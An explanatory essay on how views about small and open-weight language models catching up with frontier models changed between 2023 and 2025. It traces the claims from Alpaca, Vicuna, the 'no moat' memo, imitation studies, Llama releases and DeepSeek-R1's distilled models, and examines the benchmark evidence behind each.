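# How expectations about small AI models catching up changed from 2023 to 2025

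## What did people expect of small models in spring 2023, and how good was the evidence?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Its predictions depend on its parameters, also called weights, which are numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts. From 2023 to 2025, people in and around the AI industry changed their minds at least twice about how fast small models would catch up with the best ones. In spring 2023, many of them came to believe that the leading companies had no lasting advantage because of a run of cheap chatbots. By mid-2024, the gap looked wide to many observers. People returned to the belief that small models would catch up quickly in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model (one that writes out a long chain of working before it answers).

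A small model here means one with roughly 1 to 70 billion parameters, few enough to run on one or a few ordinary graphics cards (GPUs) or a strong laptop. A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given date.

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. They first train a base model on a very large amount of text, which takes nearly all of the computing. They then continue training it on a much smaller set of examples, such as instructions paired with good answers, so that it behaves like an assistant. This second stage is called fine-tuning, and it is called distillation when the examples come from another, usually stronger, model. *KDFP* (2026) calls the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. It distinguishes white-box distillation, which uses the teacher's internal workings, from black-box distillation, which uses only input and output text. When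 a company keeps its model behind a paid service, outsiders can only use the black-box method. The small chatbots of 2023, which researchers called imitation models, were black-box students of OpenAI's models.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and the *Glossary* from NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, defines openly released weights in much the same way. A closed model is available only through its developer's service. The gap between small and large models is different from the gap between open-weight and closed models, because a company can keep a small model to itself or release the weights of a very large one. For either gap, the lag is how long an open-weight or small model takes to reach some level of performance after a closed frontier model first reaches it. In spring 2023 hardly anybody separated the two gaps, understandably, since the open chatbots that caused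 the excitement were all small.

### Alpaca and Vicuna

Both chatbots started from LLaMA, a family of base models with 7 to 65 billion parameters that Meta made available to researchers in February 2023. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *LLaMA* that earlier work on scaling had looked for the model size that performs best for a fixed training budget, and had ignored the cost of running the model afterwards. If many people will use a model, it can make sense to train a smaller one for much longer than that work recommended. Meta's team trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions on a trillion tokens each. The 13-billion version beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on most benchmarks, and it ran on a single GPU. This was already real evidence that small models could overtake older large ones without imitation.

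LLaMA could continue a text but was poor at following instructions. A Stanford group fixed that on 13 March 2023 with Alpaca. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, gave this recipe:

1. Take 175 pairs of instructions and answers written by people.
2. Show these as examples to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3.5 generation, and have it write more of the same kind. This yielded 52,000 instructions with answers, for less than $500.
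3. Fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them. This took three hours on eight data-center GPUs and cost less than $100.

The evidence for parity was a blind comparison between Alpaca and text-davinci-003, the model that generated its training data, on an existing set of everyday requests such as writing emails and social media posts. Five of the student authors judged the responses. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. With 179 comparisons, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, so Alpaca could have been modestly worse. The requests were also easy. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that the test was limited in scale and diversity, and reported that Alpaca made things up more often than text-davinci-003 did. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania.

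People reacted more to the price than to the test. In *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, the programmer Willison (2023) presented Alpaca as an example of the "Stable Diffusion moment" he had described two days earlier, a reference to the open image generator that set off a wave of tinkering in 2022. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Alpaca* quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, as saying that people did not realize "what a big deal" the cheap retraining was.

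LMSYS, a group of researchers mostly at Californian universities, followed with Vicuna on 30 March. Vicuna was the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA fine-tuned on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on a website called ShareGPT. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the fine-tuning took a day on eight GPUs and cost about $300. The conversations were real exchanges over several turns, unlike Alpaca's single questions and answers, and Vicuna's answers were longer and better organized than Alpaca's.

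LMSYS announced that Vicuna had reached "90%" of ChatGPT's quality. The number came from an 80-question test, with ten questions in each of eight categories. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, helped write the questions and then graded the answers. It compared two chatbots' answers to each question side by side and scored each answer out of 10. ChatGPT received 693 points in total and Vicuna 638, or 92% of ChatGPT's total. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as equal to or better than ChatGPT's on 45% of the questions.

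A footnote to the headline called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific", and the scores had at least two problems. First, even a weak model could score high. On a chart that circulated widely that spring, plain LLaMA was rated at 68% of ChatGPT, although it often failed to do what the user asked. A model that scored 92% was therefore far from having nine tenths of ChatGPT's abilities. Second, GPT-4 graded Vicuna's answers relative to those of the model it was compared with, but LMSYS added up the grades as if they were absolute. On the same questions, Vicuna scored 704 against Alpaca, 694 against LLaMA, 655.5 against Google's Bard and 638 against ChatGPT.

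A few months later, the same group checked its method more carefully in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time when neither declared a tie, slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other (81%). That made it a decent substitute for human judges of which answer people prefer, but it was bad at grading mathematics. With the default prompt, it accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials. The group also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many academic subjects, and on MT-Bench, a new set of 80 two-turn questions that GPT-4 grades out of 10. The win rates below are the share of comparisons that each model won against the others in the study.

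| Model | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Win rate in writing | Win rate in math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 2.61 | 15.1% | 7.5% |
| Vicuna-13B | 52.1 | 6.39 | 39.7% | 18.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 70.0 | 7.94 | 50.9% | 63.8% |
| GPT-4 | 86.4 | 8.99 | 61.2% | 66.1% |

Fine-tuning LLaMA to make Vicuna closed about 71% of the gap with GPT-3.5, the model behind the ordinary version of ChatGPT, on MT-Bench, but only about 22% on MMLU. The difference was even larger for a 7-billion-parameter version that the group trained on only 3,000 selected conversations. Training raised its MT-Bench score from 2.74 to 5.95, but its MMLU score by only two points.

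### The "no moat" memo

In early April, before any of these checks existed, a senior software engineer at Google named Luke Sernau posted an essay on an internal system. Love, Metz and Alba (2023), in *'We have no secret sauce'*, reported that Google employees shared it thousands of times. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis published the text on 4 May as Patel and Ahmad (2023), *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. In business, a moat is an advantage that competitors cannot easily copy. Sernau thought Google's models were still slightly better than open-source ones, but that the gap was closing very quickly. He expected open source to win the race, rather than Google or OpenAI.

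His argument rests on several premises, and they are not equally strong.

Sernau began with the cost of fine-tuning, which low-rank adaptation, a technique introduced in *LoRA* (2021), had cut drastically. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every number in the model's weight matrices. LoRA freezes a matrix *W* and learns only a correction to it, the product *BA* of two thin matrices. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, a typical matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million entries. If *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, the correction takes 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer. For GPT-3, LoRA cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of as much as 10,000. Sernau put the price of such an update at around $100 for the popular model sizes.

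Next, he held that these improvements stack. One person can add instruction-following, another dialogue and a third tool use, and everyone can apply all the corrections to the same base model. Each correction has low rank (it can change the matrix only along a few directions), but the sum of many can have a higher rank. A company that trains a new giant model from scratch discards this accumulated work. The mathematics is right, but it shows only that many small corrections could add up to an arbitrary change, not that they add up to a more capable model. Reaching full rank in a matrix of LLaMA's size would also take at least 512 rank-8 corrections.

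He inferred that because improvements to small models were cheap and could be stacked, many people making them every day would overtake a few teams retraining large models every few months. He also thought customers would not pay for a restricted model if a free, unrestricted one was comparable in quality.

Of these, only the claim that fast iteration beats size is really about small models. Stacking and the unwillingness to pay are about openness, because outsiders can build on a model only if they have its weights, and a free 500-billion-parameter model would undercut Google's prices just as a free 13-billion one would. LoRA made fine-tuning cheaper, but that alone didn't favor small models over large ones or open models over closed ones. It requires access to the weights, which the owner of a closed model has, and the LoRA paper's showcase was GPT-3, which was both large and closed.

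Sernau's argument also depended on the free models already being comparable. He wrote that the best of them were "largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT", and cited Vicuna's score (while calling the evaluation method suspect) and Koala, a similar chatbot from Berkeley. He contrasted about $100 and 13 billion parameters with Google's $10 million and 540 billion. But the $100 covered only the fine-tuning. LMSYS listed 135,000 GPU-hours for training the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA. At roughly $4 per GPU-hour, the rate implied by Stanford's bill, that comes to about half a million dollars, which Meta had paid. The open-source community moved so quickly that spring because someone leaked LLaMA's weights in early March, and Sernau didn't explain who would pay for the next base model, beyond advising Google to release some small ones.

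In their introduction to the memo on SemiAnalysis, Patel and Ahmad said they disagreed with it, as did other researchers they had asked. Opinion elsewhere was mixed. Willison (2023), in *Leaked Google document*, called it the most interesting piece of writing he had seen about language models in a while. In a live discussion that week, transcribed in Latent Space's *No Moat*, he found the argument very convincing but thought no open model quite matched GPT-3.5 yet. The hosts also cited Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI and a prominent champion of open models, who expected closed models to always stay ahead because their developers can use whatever the open community invents.

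Votes from ordinary users arrived within days. LMSYS had set up Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and pick the better answer. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023) used 13,000 votes to calculate Elo ratings, the system used in chess. GPT-4 scored 1274, GPT-3.5 scored 1155 and Vicuna scored 1083. The 72-point gap between Vicuna and GPT-3.5 means that Vicuna should win about 40% of their contests, which is close enough to suggest that the GPT-4 grading had not been badly off as a measure of what people like. Vicuna was further behind GPT-4, which won 82% of their matches, excluding ties. Sernau had compared the open models with ChatGPT, which was then OpenAI's second-best product, behind GPT-4.

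LMSYS was still "very optimistic" that open models would catch up, because Google's new PaLM 2 outperformed its larger predecessor. That was a good reason to expect progress from small models, but since PaLM 2 was closed, it was no evidence that open models would improve.

### The Berkeley imitation study

Geng, Gudibande and colleagues (2023), in *Koala*, fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on ChatGPT conversations and other public data for less than $100. About 100 crowd workers compared Koala's answers with ChatGPT's on 180 real user questions, and in more than half of the cases they preferred Koala's or called it a tie. The team concluded that the community should perhaps put its effort into well-chosen data rather than larger models, aView it soon turned against. It also worried that small models might pick up the confident style of large ones before the facts.

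In May, seven members of that team and one new colleague published a test of this worry, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023). They trained imitation models on ChatGPT's answers, varying the amount of imitation data and the base model separately. The data ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens, and the base models were GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 or 13 billion.

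At first the results looked like Koala's. Around 70 crowd workers compared answers to 255 prompts and rated about 70% of the best imitation model's outputs as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests with checkable answers, in general knowledge, factual questions and programming, broad imitation did not improve scores, and more data left them flat or lowered them. The conference version, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), gives fuller figures. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that can be answered from Wikipedia, LLaMA-13B scored 20 before fine-tuning on the broad mix of ChatGPT conversations and 15 after. ChatGPT scored 31.

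The raters and the tests disagreed because they measured different things. The imitation model copied the form of ChatGPT's answers almost perfectly. Gudibande and colleagues found that when ChatGPT answered with a list, plain LLaMA did so 13% of the time, the imitation model 81%, and ChatGPT itself, answering a second time, 83%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% for plain LLaMA to 98% for the imitation model, the same as for ChatGPT. In one example from the paper, an answer about reinforcement learning has an overview, a neat list and a closing summary, but its content is wrong throughout. A crowd worker without training in the subject, paid about $15 an hour, would have had little chance of noticing. The team had also removed programming questions from the human test because crowd workers could not judge them reliably, and programming was one of the areas where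 imitation failed.

Changing the base model had a much larger effect. With the same kind of imitation data, scores rose steadily from the 1.5-billion-parameter model to the 13-billion one. Gudibande and colleagues explained this with a view others had already proposed, that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge during base training and a little fine-tuning only teaches it to bring that knowledge out in a useful form. The imitation data amounted to perhaps a thousandth of the base model's training text, too little to supply what LLaMA had never learned. They concluded that open-source developers should work on better base models instead of more imitation, and that a company that can train a superior base model does have a defensible advantage. The result undercuts Sernau's assumption that the best free models were already comparable to ChatGPT, on which the rest of the memo depended. It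 doesn't test stacking, since the team did not try combining a series of separate LoRA updates.

The Berkeley paper's finding is narrower than its title. Imitating a single skill worked well. After training on 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions of the Natural Questions type, LLaMA-13B's score rose from 20 to 27, compared with ChatGPT's 31. The evidence on base models is also rough, because the team used size as a stand-in for quality, but GPT-2 and LLaMA differ in age and training data as well. ChatGPT's developers might have trained it on some of the test questions, which would inflate its lead. Later evaluators tried to avoid this problem by keeping their benchmark questions private. Unlike the Berkeley team, Zheng and colleagues, who used similar ShareGPT conversations, saw MMLU scores rise as they added data, by 5 points for the 13-billion-parameter model and 12 for the 7-billion one.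 Their largest training set was more than twice the size of Berkeley's, which may account for part of the disagreement. The Berkeley team softened the text for the 2024 version, removing the flat statement that imitation "is a false promise".

The study recommended building better base models, and LLaMA had just shown that a better base model didn't have to be bigger. So the study didn't rule out further improvement in small models either.

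Microsoft researchers responded in June 2023 with Orca, another 13-billion-parameter model. Subhabrata Mukherjee and colleagues argued that earlier imitation models had learned from short answers that gave the teacher's conclusions without its reasoning. They had GPT-4 and ChatGPT explain their answers step by step and trained Orca on the explanations. On Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, Orca scored more than twice as high as Vicuna-13B and about level with ChatGPT. The benchmark has checkable answers, so a confident style could not have produced this result. But Orca was trained on roughly five million responses from ChatGPT and one million from GPT-4, about a hundred times as many examples as Alpaca, and the Berkeley group had already said that broad imitation might work if the data set were far larger and more varied. Orca also remained well behind GPT-4. Gudibande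 and colleagues had expected such a ceiling, since a model that learns by copying another is roughly limited to what its teacher can do.

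## Why did the gap look wide in 2024, and when did opinion begin to turn?

The enthusiasts of spring 2023 had compared small models with ChatGPT, although OpenAI had released the much stronger GPT-4 on 14 March, the day after Stanford released Alpaca. A small model could have matched ChatGPT and still been well behind the frontier. The open models of that year didn't even match ChatGPT. In 2026, SemiAnalysis averaged scores on four benchmarks, on a scale where the best result of the period is 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 75.7, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, averaged 39.9.

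### GPT-4 without rivals

Closed competitors with far more money than the open-source community didn't match GPT-4 in 2023 either. In *Stuff we figured out about AI in 2023*, published on 31 December, Willison (2023) titled one section "We don't yet know how to build GPT-4". He was surprised that nobody had beaten a model that was almost a year old, and he concluded that OpenAI had some substantial tricks it hadn't shared.

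Willison had found the "no moat" memo very convincing in May, and he still agreed with much of it. He wrote that language models had turned out to be "quite easy to build", and he put the computing cost of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, at about $35,000. He ran several open models on his laptop and one on his phone. He also thought open models had a huge advantage because thousands of researchers and hobbyists were competing to improve them. But after most of a year, their work hadn't produced a model as good as GPT-4.

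Other companies reached roughly GPT-4's level less than ten weeks later. On 8 March 2024, *The GPT-4 barrier has finally been broken* (Willison, 2024) listed four models from the previous four weeks that scored near or above GPT-4: Google's Gemini 1.5, Mistral Large, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Inflection-2.5. If OpenAI did have secret tricks, several companies had either found them or done without them. Before then, they may have lacked mainly time and money.

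All four models were closed, and none of their developers disclosed the training data. Mistral, a French company, had become known for open-weight models small enough to run on Willison's phone and laptop, but it did not release the weights of Mistral Large. In one respect, open models were in a worse position than in December, because GPT-4 now had several closed rivals but still no open one.

### The case for a widening gap

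Probably in spring 2024, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who invests in many AI companies, told Stanford students that he went back and forth every six months on whether the gap between the frontier models and everybody else was shrinking. According to the transcript in Scraps from the Loft's *The Impact of AI Advancements*, he had been convinced six months earlier that it was, and had put a lot of money into small companies. Now the gap seemed to him to be growing, and he was "not so sure" about those bets. Two details suggest the date of the talk. The US government was still trying to ban TikTok, and the interviewer had recently seen Claude at the top of a leaderboard, which fits the weeks after the release of Claude 3 Opus on 4 March. That would put Schmidt's optimistic phase in autumn 2023.

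Schmidt's main reason was money. The big companies were telling him that they needed between $10 billion and $100 billion, and he said that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected to need about $300 billion. Schmidt doubted that the United States had enough electricity for this. He also expected Mistral, one of his own investments, to keep its next model closed because it was too expensive to give away.

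The other reason people expected a wide gap was secrecy. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) traces this to GPT-3, after which OpenAI and much of the industry kept their weights and training procedures private. Secrecy mattered more by 2024, when the best models were well ahead of any whose training methods had been published.

Combined with the Berkeley imitation study, these points make a fairly strong argument for a wide gap. An open chatbot depends on its base model, and the next generation of base models will cost billions. A company that spends billions on a model needs customers to pay for it, so it won't give away the weights. A rich newcomer who wants to give a model away still has to rediscover the methods. Schmidt's smallest figure is about 20,000 times what Meta had paid for the computing used to train the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, although his figure is for everything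 a company needs, not a single training run.

There were weak points in it even then:

- Schmidt got his figures from companies that were trying to raise the money, and they had an interest in making the cost of entry look high.
- The figures were for going beyond the current frontier. They don't say what it costs to reach GPT-4's level a year or two after OpenAI did, with better chips and some idea of what works.
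- Not every developer lives off selling access to its models. Meta doesn't, and it could afford to train very large ones.

Some people at the leading companies also expected progress at the frontier to speed up. Marking the first anniversary of GPT-4, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI and soon to become known for his essay *Situational Awareness*, predicted that the past twelve months would prove the slowest for AI progress for quite some time. Willison (2024) quoted the remark on 16 March. Faster progress at the frontier would give followers more to catch up with, but it wouldn't necessarily lengthen their lag if they sped up too.

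Some of the statistics that seemed to support the pessimists at the time were poor evidence. In May 2024, *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* examined 45 prominent language models from 2019 to 2024 and plotted their Chatbot Arena ratings against the share of their code and data that the developers had kept closed. The most open models, such as T5 and Pythia, had the lowest ratings. But T5 dates from 2019, and both families are small by the standards of 2024. The plot doesn't separate openness from age and size, so it can't show how far a new open model would trail a new closed one.

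A better test had come in April, when Meta released Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, which is small by the definition used here. According to *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024), it tied with or beat Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet, closed models only a month or two older, on multiple benchmarks. Willison had just counted Gemini 1.5 among GPT-4's rivals. On those benchmarks, a small open model was already close to GPT-4's class at about the time Schmidt was telling students that the gap was growing. On SemiAnalysis's composite, however, open models took until July 2024 to catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the choice of benchmarks can evidently move such dates by many months.

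### Opinion turns, July to December 2024

Optimism began to return in mid-2024, though people often date its return to the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters. The *2024 Impact Report* from Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures trends in AI, names it and DeepSeek V3, which followed in December, as the first downloadable models comparable to GPT-4. Pessimists had thought nobody would release such a model. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in an open letter that he expected future Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry.

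By October, others were describing a much narrower gap. Fortune (2024) reported that the annual State of AI report, by the investor Nathan Benaich and his collaborators, had found OpenAI's lead largely gone, with Llama 3.1 405B among the models that had caught up. An evaluation from the same month by SuperCLUE, a Chinese testing group, put Chinese open models ahead of foreign open ones and close to the best closed models, according to a translation in the newsletter ChinAI. SuperCLUE tests understanding of Chinese, which probably helps Chinese developers, so this result may not carry over to other languages.

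Epoch AI then tried to measure the lag directly. As TIME reported in November 2024, Epoch's researchers analyzed hundreds of notable models released since 2018. They compared open and closed models by their scores on benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, and by the amount of computing used to train them. Training compute is a rough proxy for ability because training methods improve, so a later model can reach the same performance with less computing.

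Ben Cottier, who led the study, put the average lag at about one year. Llama 3.1 405B took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) gives Epoch AI's range as 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, and says that Epoch AI expected the gap to close rapidly. TIME reported more cautiously that the gap could shrink if Meta released its next model, Llama 4, openly, as most people expected. Epoch AI's later measurements found shorter lags.

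The study compared open and closed models of any size. A model with 405 billion parameters needs a server with several data-center GPUs, so its release did little for people who wanted to run a good model at home. Size hardly mattered to regulators, however. Elizabeth Seger of Demos, a British think tank, told TIME that if the gap kept widening, any danger would appear first in closed models, which are easier to regulate. If it narrowed, she said, governments would need to think much harder about open models, because no central body controls them.

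Schmidt reversed himself again that same month. In a Bloomberg interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, he said he had been wrong to believe that China was two to two and a half years behind the United States. At Stanford he had put the American lead at a couple of years and guessed that it would grow by a few more. Now he thought China had caught up or was very close behind, which he "never thought would be possible". He based this on models from the previous couple of weeks, Alibaba's Qwen and one the transcript spells "Hongyong", almost certainly Tencent's Hunyuan. This dates the interview to November 2024, because Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that month and Clark (2024), in *Import AI 391*, discussed Hunyuan-Large on 11 November.

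Schmidt was talking about the gap between countries, which is separate from the other two. His examples were open-weight models, so his remark bears on whether open models could compete. It is less relevant to small models, since Hunyuan-Large uses 52 billion parameters for each token but has several times as many in total. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was more guarded than Schmidt. He called Hunyuan-Large a world-class open-weight model. He thought Tencent's team might compete with OpenAI and Anthropic if it had as much computing power as they did, so in his view money and chips still mattered a great deal.

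Most of the evidence on small models came in December. On December 9, Willison (2024) described running Meta's new 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 in *I can now run a GPT-4 class model on my laptop*. He used the same laptop on which he had run the first LLaMA in March 2023. He had assumed that any model as useful as GPT-4 would need many times the resources of a consumer laptop. Meta said Llama 3.3 was about as good as Llama 3.1 405B, which was almost six times larger and five months old.

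The 70-billion-parameter model fit on Willison's laptop because of quantization, which means storing each parameter with less precision. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, the model takes up 140 gigabytes, and the laptop had 64. At around 4 bits, it takes up about 35. Willison downloaded two slightly different versions, of 37 and 42 gigabytes, and his first attempt still crashed the laptop.

For an independent check, Willison used LiveBench, a set of tests designed so that models can't have seen the questions in training. Llama 3.3 averaged 49.8, the same as the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, slightly above Claude 3 Opus at 48.5 and below Llama 3.1 405B at 52.0. Willison cautioned that Llama 3.3 had the best score of all models on following instructions, which probably raised its average, and that LiveBench had tested the full-precision model, which is likely to be better than the compressed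 one on his laptop.

Three weeks later, on 31 December, Willison (2024) wrote in *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024* that the situation had "changed completely" since his statement a year earlier. On the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, 70 models from 18 organizations ranked above the original GPT-4. One of the 18, Princeton University, had presumably fine-tuned another organization's base model. Style can sway Arena voters, so a higher rank doesn't prove that all 70 models knew or could do more than GPT-4. But LiveBench and Epoch AI's benchmarks, which have checkable answers, had also shown large gains.

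The table puts together the dates at which different kinds of models reached GPT-4's level, going by the judgments of Willison and Epoch AI.

| Kind of model | Example | Date | Time after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Gemini 1.5 | February 2024 | 11 months |
| Open-weight, any size | Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 16 months |
| Open-weight and small | Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 21 months |

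The last row is the least certain, given how well the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 had done in April. Cheap closed models had improved as well. OpenAI charged $1 per million input tokens for GPT-3.5 Turbo at the end of 2023. A year later it charged 15 cents for GPT-4o mini, which Willison considered massively more capable. OpenAI hasn't said how large GPT-4o mini is, but the price suggests it takes little computing to run.

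### The objection from o1

All of this measures how long others took to match the GPT-4 of March 2023, but the best models had improved in the meantime. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely known reasoning model.

At the end of 2023, Rob Toews, a partner at the investment firm Radical Ventures, forecast that the most advanced closed models would keep outperforming the most advanced open ones "by a meaningful margin" in 2024. He graded this forecast as right in his scorecard at the end of that year (Radical Ventures, 2024). He granted that Llama 3 and the delays to GPT-5 might have led people to think the gap was closing, but he thought o1 showed that it was not. Epoch AI's figures support him. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, o1 beat Phi-4, the best downloadable model at the time, by 20 percentage points, and on the hardest problems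 of the MATH benchmark it led by 29 points.

Toews conceded that open alternatives had already emerged and that one, Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, appeared to rival o1. But he argued that following is easier than leading, and that the most important innovations still came from closed laboratories. That may well be true, but his forecast was about the gap in performance. His reply also weakens the argument from cost, because if following is so much easier, the billions that Schmidt heard about are what it costs to get there first.

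Alibaba released QwQ on 28 November, eleven weeks after the preview of o1. It had 32 billion parameters, and Willison ran it on his laptop. But it is hard to say how close it came to matching o1. Epoch AI names Phi-4 as the best downloadable model in its comparison, which would be odd if QwQ had matched o1, unless Epoch AI hadn't tested QwQ.

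## What did DeepSeek-R1 show about small models, and who changed their mind?

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a very large reasoning model, and six small models distilled from it. R1 drew most of the attention, and the stock of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell by about 17%. R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, but storing them all, even at 4 bits each, would take about 335 gigabytes, more than five times the memory of the laptop on which Willison had run Llama 3.3.

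R1 is therefore evidence about how open-weight models compare with closed ones. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares it with the December 2024 version of o1. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics exam with 30 questions, R1 scored 79.8% and o1 scored 79.2%. But o1 led by four points on GPQA Diamond and by 17 on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall. The six models distilled from R1 are much better evidence about small models.

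### How DeepSeek made the small models

The recipe had five steps:

1. Take DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model behind December's V3, and fine-tune it on a few thousand readable examples of long reasoning.
2. Train it further with reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics, programming, science and logic. The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the final answers or runs the code, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely.
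3. Have the resulting model write several solutions to each of a large set of problems. Keep only the correct ones, and discard those that mix languages or are hard to read. This yielded about 600,000 samples.
4. Add about 200,000 samples of other kinds, such as writing, translation and factual questions, taken partly from V3's own training data.
5. Fine-tune existing open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on all 800,000.

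The last step was ordinary fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had full access to the teacher's internal workings but trained the students only on text the teacher generated, which is why the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka says this is not distillation in the traditional sense. Anyone with the same text could therefore have trained them the same way.

DeepSeek compared the results with o1-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of o1 that OpenAI had released in September 2024. The first four columns are percentages. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, and the Codeforces rating works like a chess rating for programming contests.

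| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 | 759 |
| o1-mini | 63.6 | 90.0 | 60.0 | 53.8 | 1820 |
| R1 distilled, Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 |
| R1 distilled, Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1189 |
| R1 distilled, Llama 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 1205 |
| R1 distilled, Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1481 |
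| R1 distilled, Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1691 |
| R1 distilled, Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 1633 |

The 32-billion-parameter model beat o1-mini on four of the five tests and lost on Codeforces. Even the 14-billion one, which fits on an ordinary laptop, beat o1-mini on both mathematics tests and came within a point of it on two others. But the six models had not caught up with the frontier. The full o1 scored 75.7% on GPQA Diamond, ten points more than the best of them.

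The choice of tests also made the small models look better. DeepSeek published their results only in mathematics, science and programming, not factual recall. o1-mini scored 7% on SimpleQA, where GPT-4o scored 38%, so a model can evidently be good at this kind of reasoning but poor at factual recall. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME but 16 points lower on GPQA Diamond.

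### Distillation against direct training

DeepSeek also tried to make a small reasoning model without distilling from a larger one, by training Qwen2.5-32B directly with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. The resulting model was about as good as Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, scoring 47.0% on AIME and 40.2% on LiveCodeBench. The distilled version of the same base model scored 72.6% on AIME and 57.2% on LiveCodeBench.

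The mathematics of the training method suggests one reason for the difference. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and the method scores answer *i* relative to the group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of *r*) / (standard deviation of *r*)

Here *r*ᵢ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. DeepSeek also rewarded the right format, which I leave out of the formula.

In DeepSeek's largest run of this kind, each group had 16 answers. If 4 of the 16 are correct, each correct answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, they get the same score and the model learns nothing from that question. With reinforcement learning, a model can therefore learn only from problems it already solves some of the time, while a distilled student is also trained on full solutions to problems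 it has never solved. DeepSeek didn't test this explanation, but it concluded that the reasoning patterns larger base models discover are crucial.

If that is right, small models can follow quickly, but only after somebody trains a large reasoning model and lets others see its reasoning. The comparison also leaves out the cost of training that large model. DeepSeek called distillation economical and effective, but thought going beyond the current frontier might still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

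### Why it worked better than the imitation of 2023

The imitation models of 2023 had mostly picked up their teacher's style. DeepSeek's reasoning samples, by contrast, spelled out the working, as Orca's had, and included checks and corrections. DeepSeek could also verify most of them, so its students rarely learned from confident mistakes. And the base models had improved a great deal since LLaMA. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) concluded in the journal version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, that base models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power bring it out.

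An experiment from the same month helps to weigh these explanations. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,000 questions and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a closed reasoning model, write out its reasoning on each. They then picked 1,000 difficult, varied and well-formatted examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 data-center GPUs, or about seven GPU-hours.

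The model's AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and budget forcing raised it further, to 56.7%, compared with 44.6% for OpenAI's o1-preview. In budget forcing, whenever the model was about to stop reasoning, the software suppressed the stop marker and added the word "Wait", which often led the model to recheck its work. On GPQA Diamond, however, s1 scored 59.6%, below o1-preview's 73.3%. It was also still well behind DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model on AIME.

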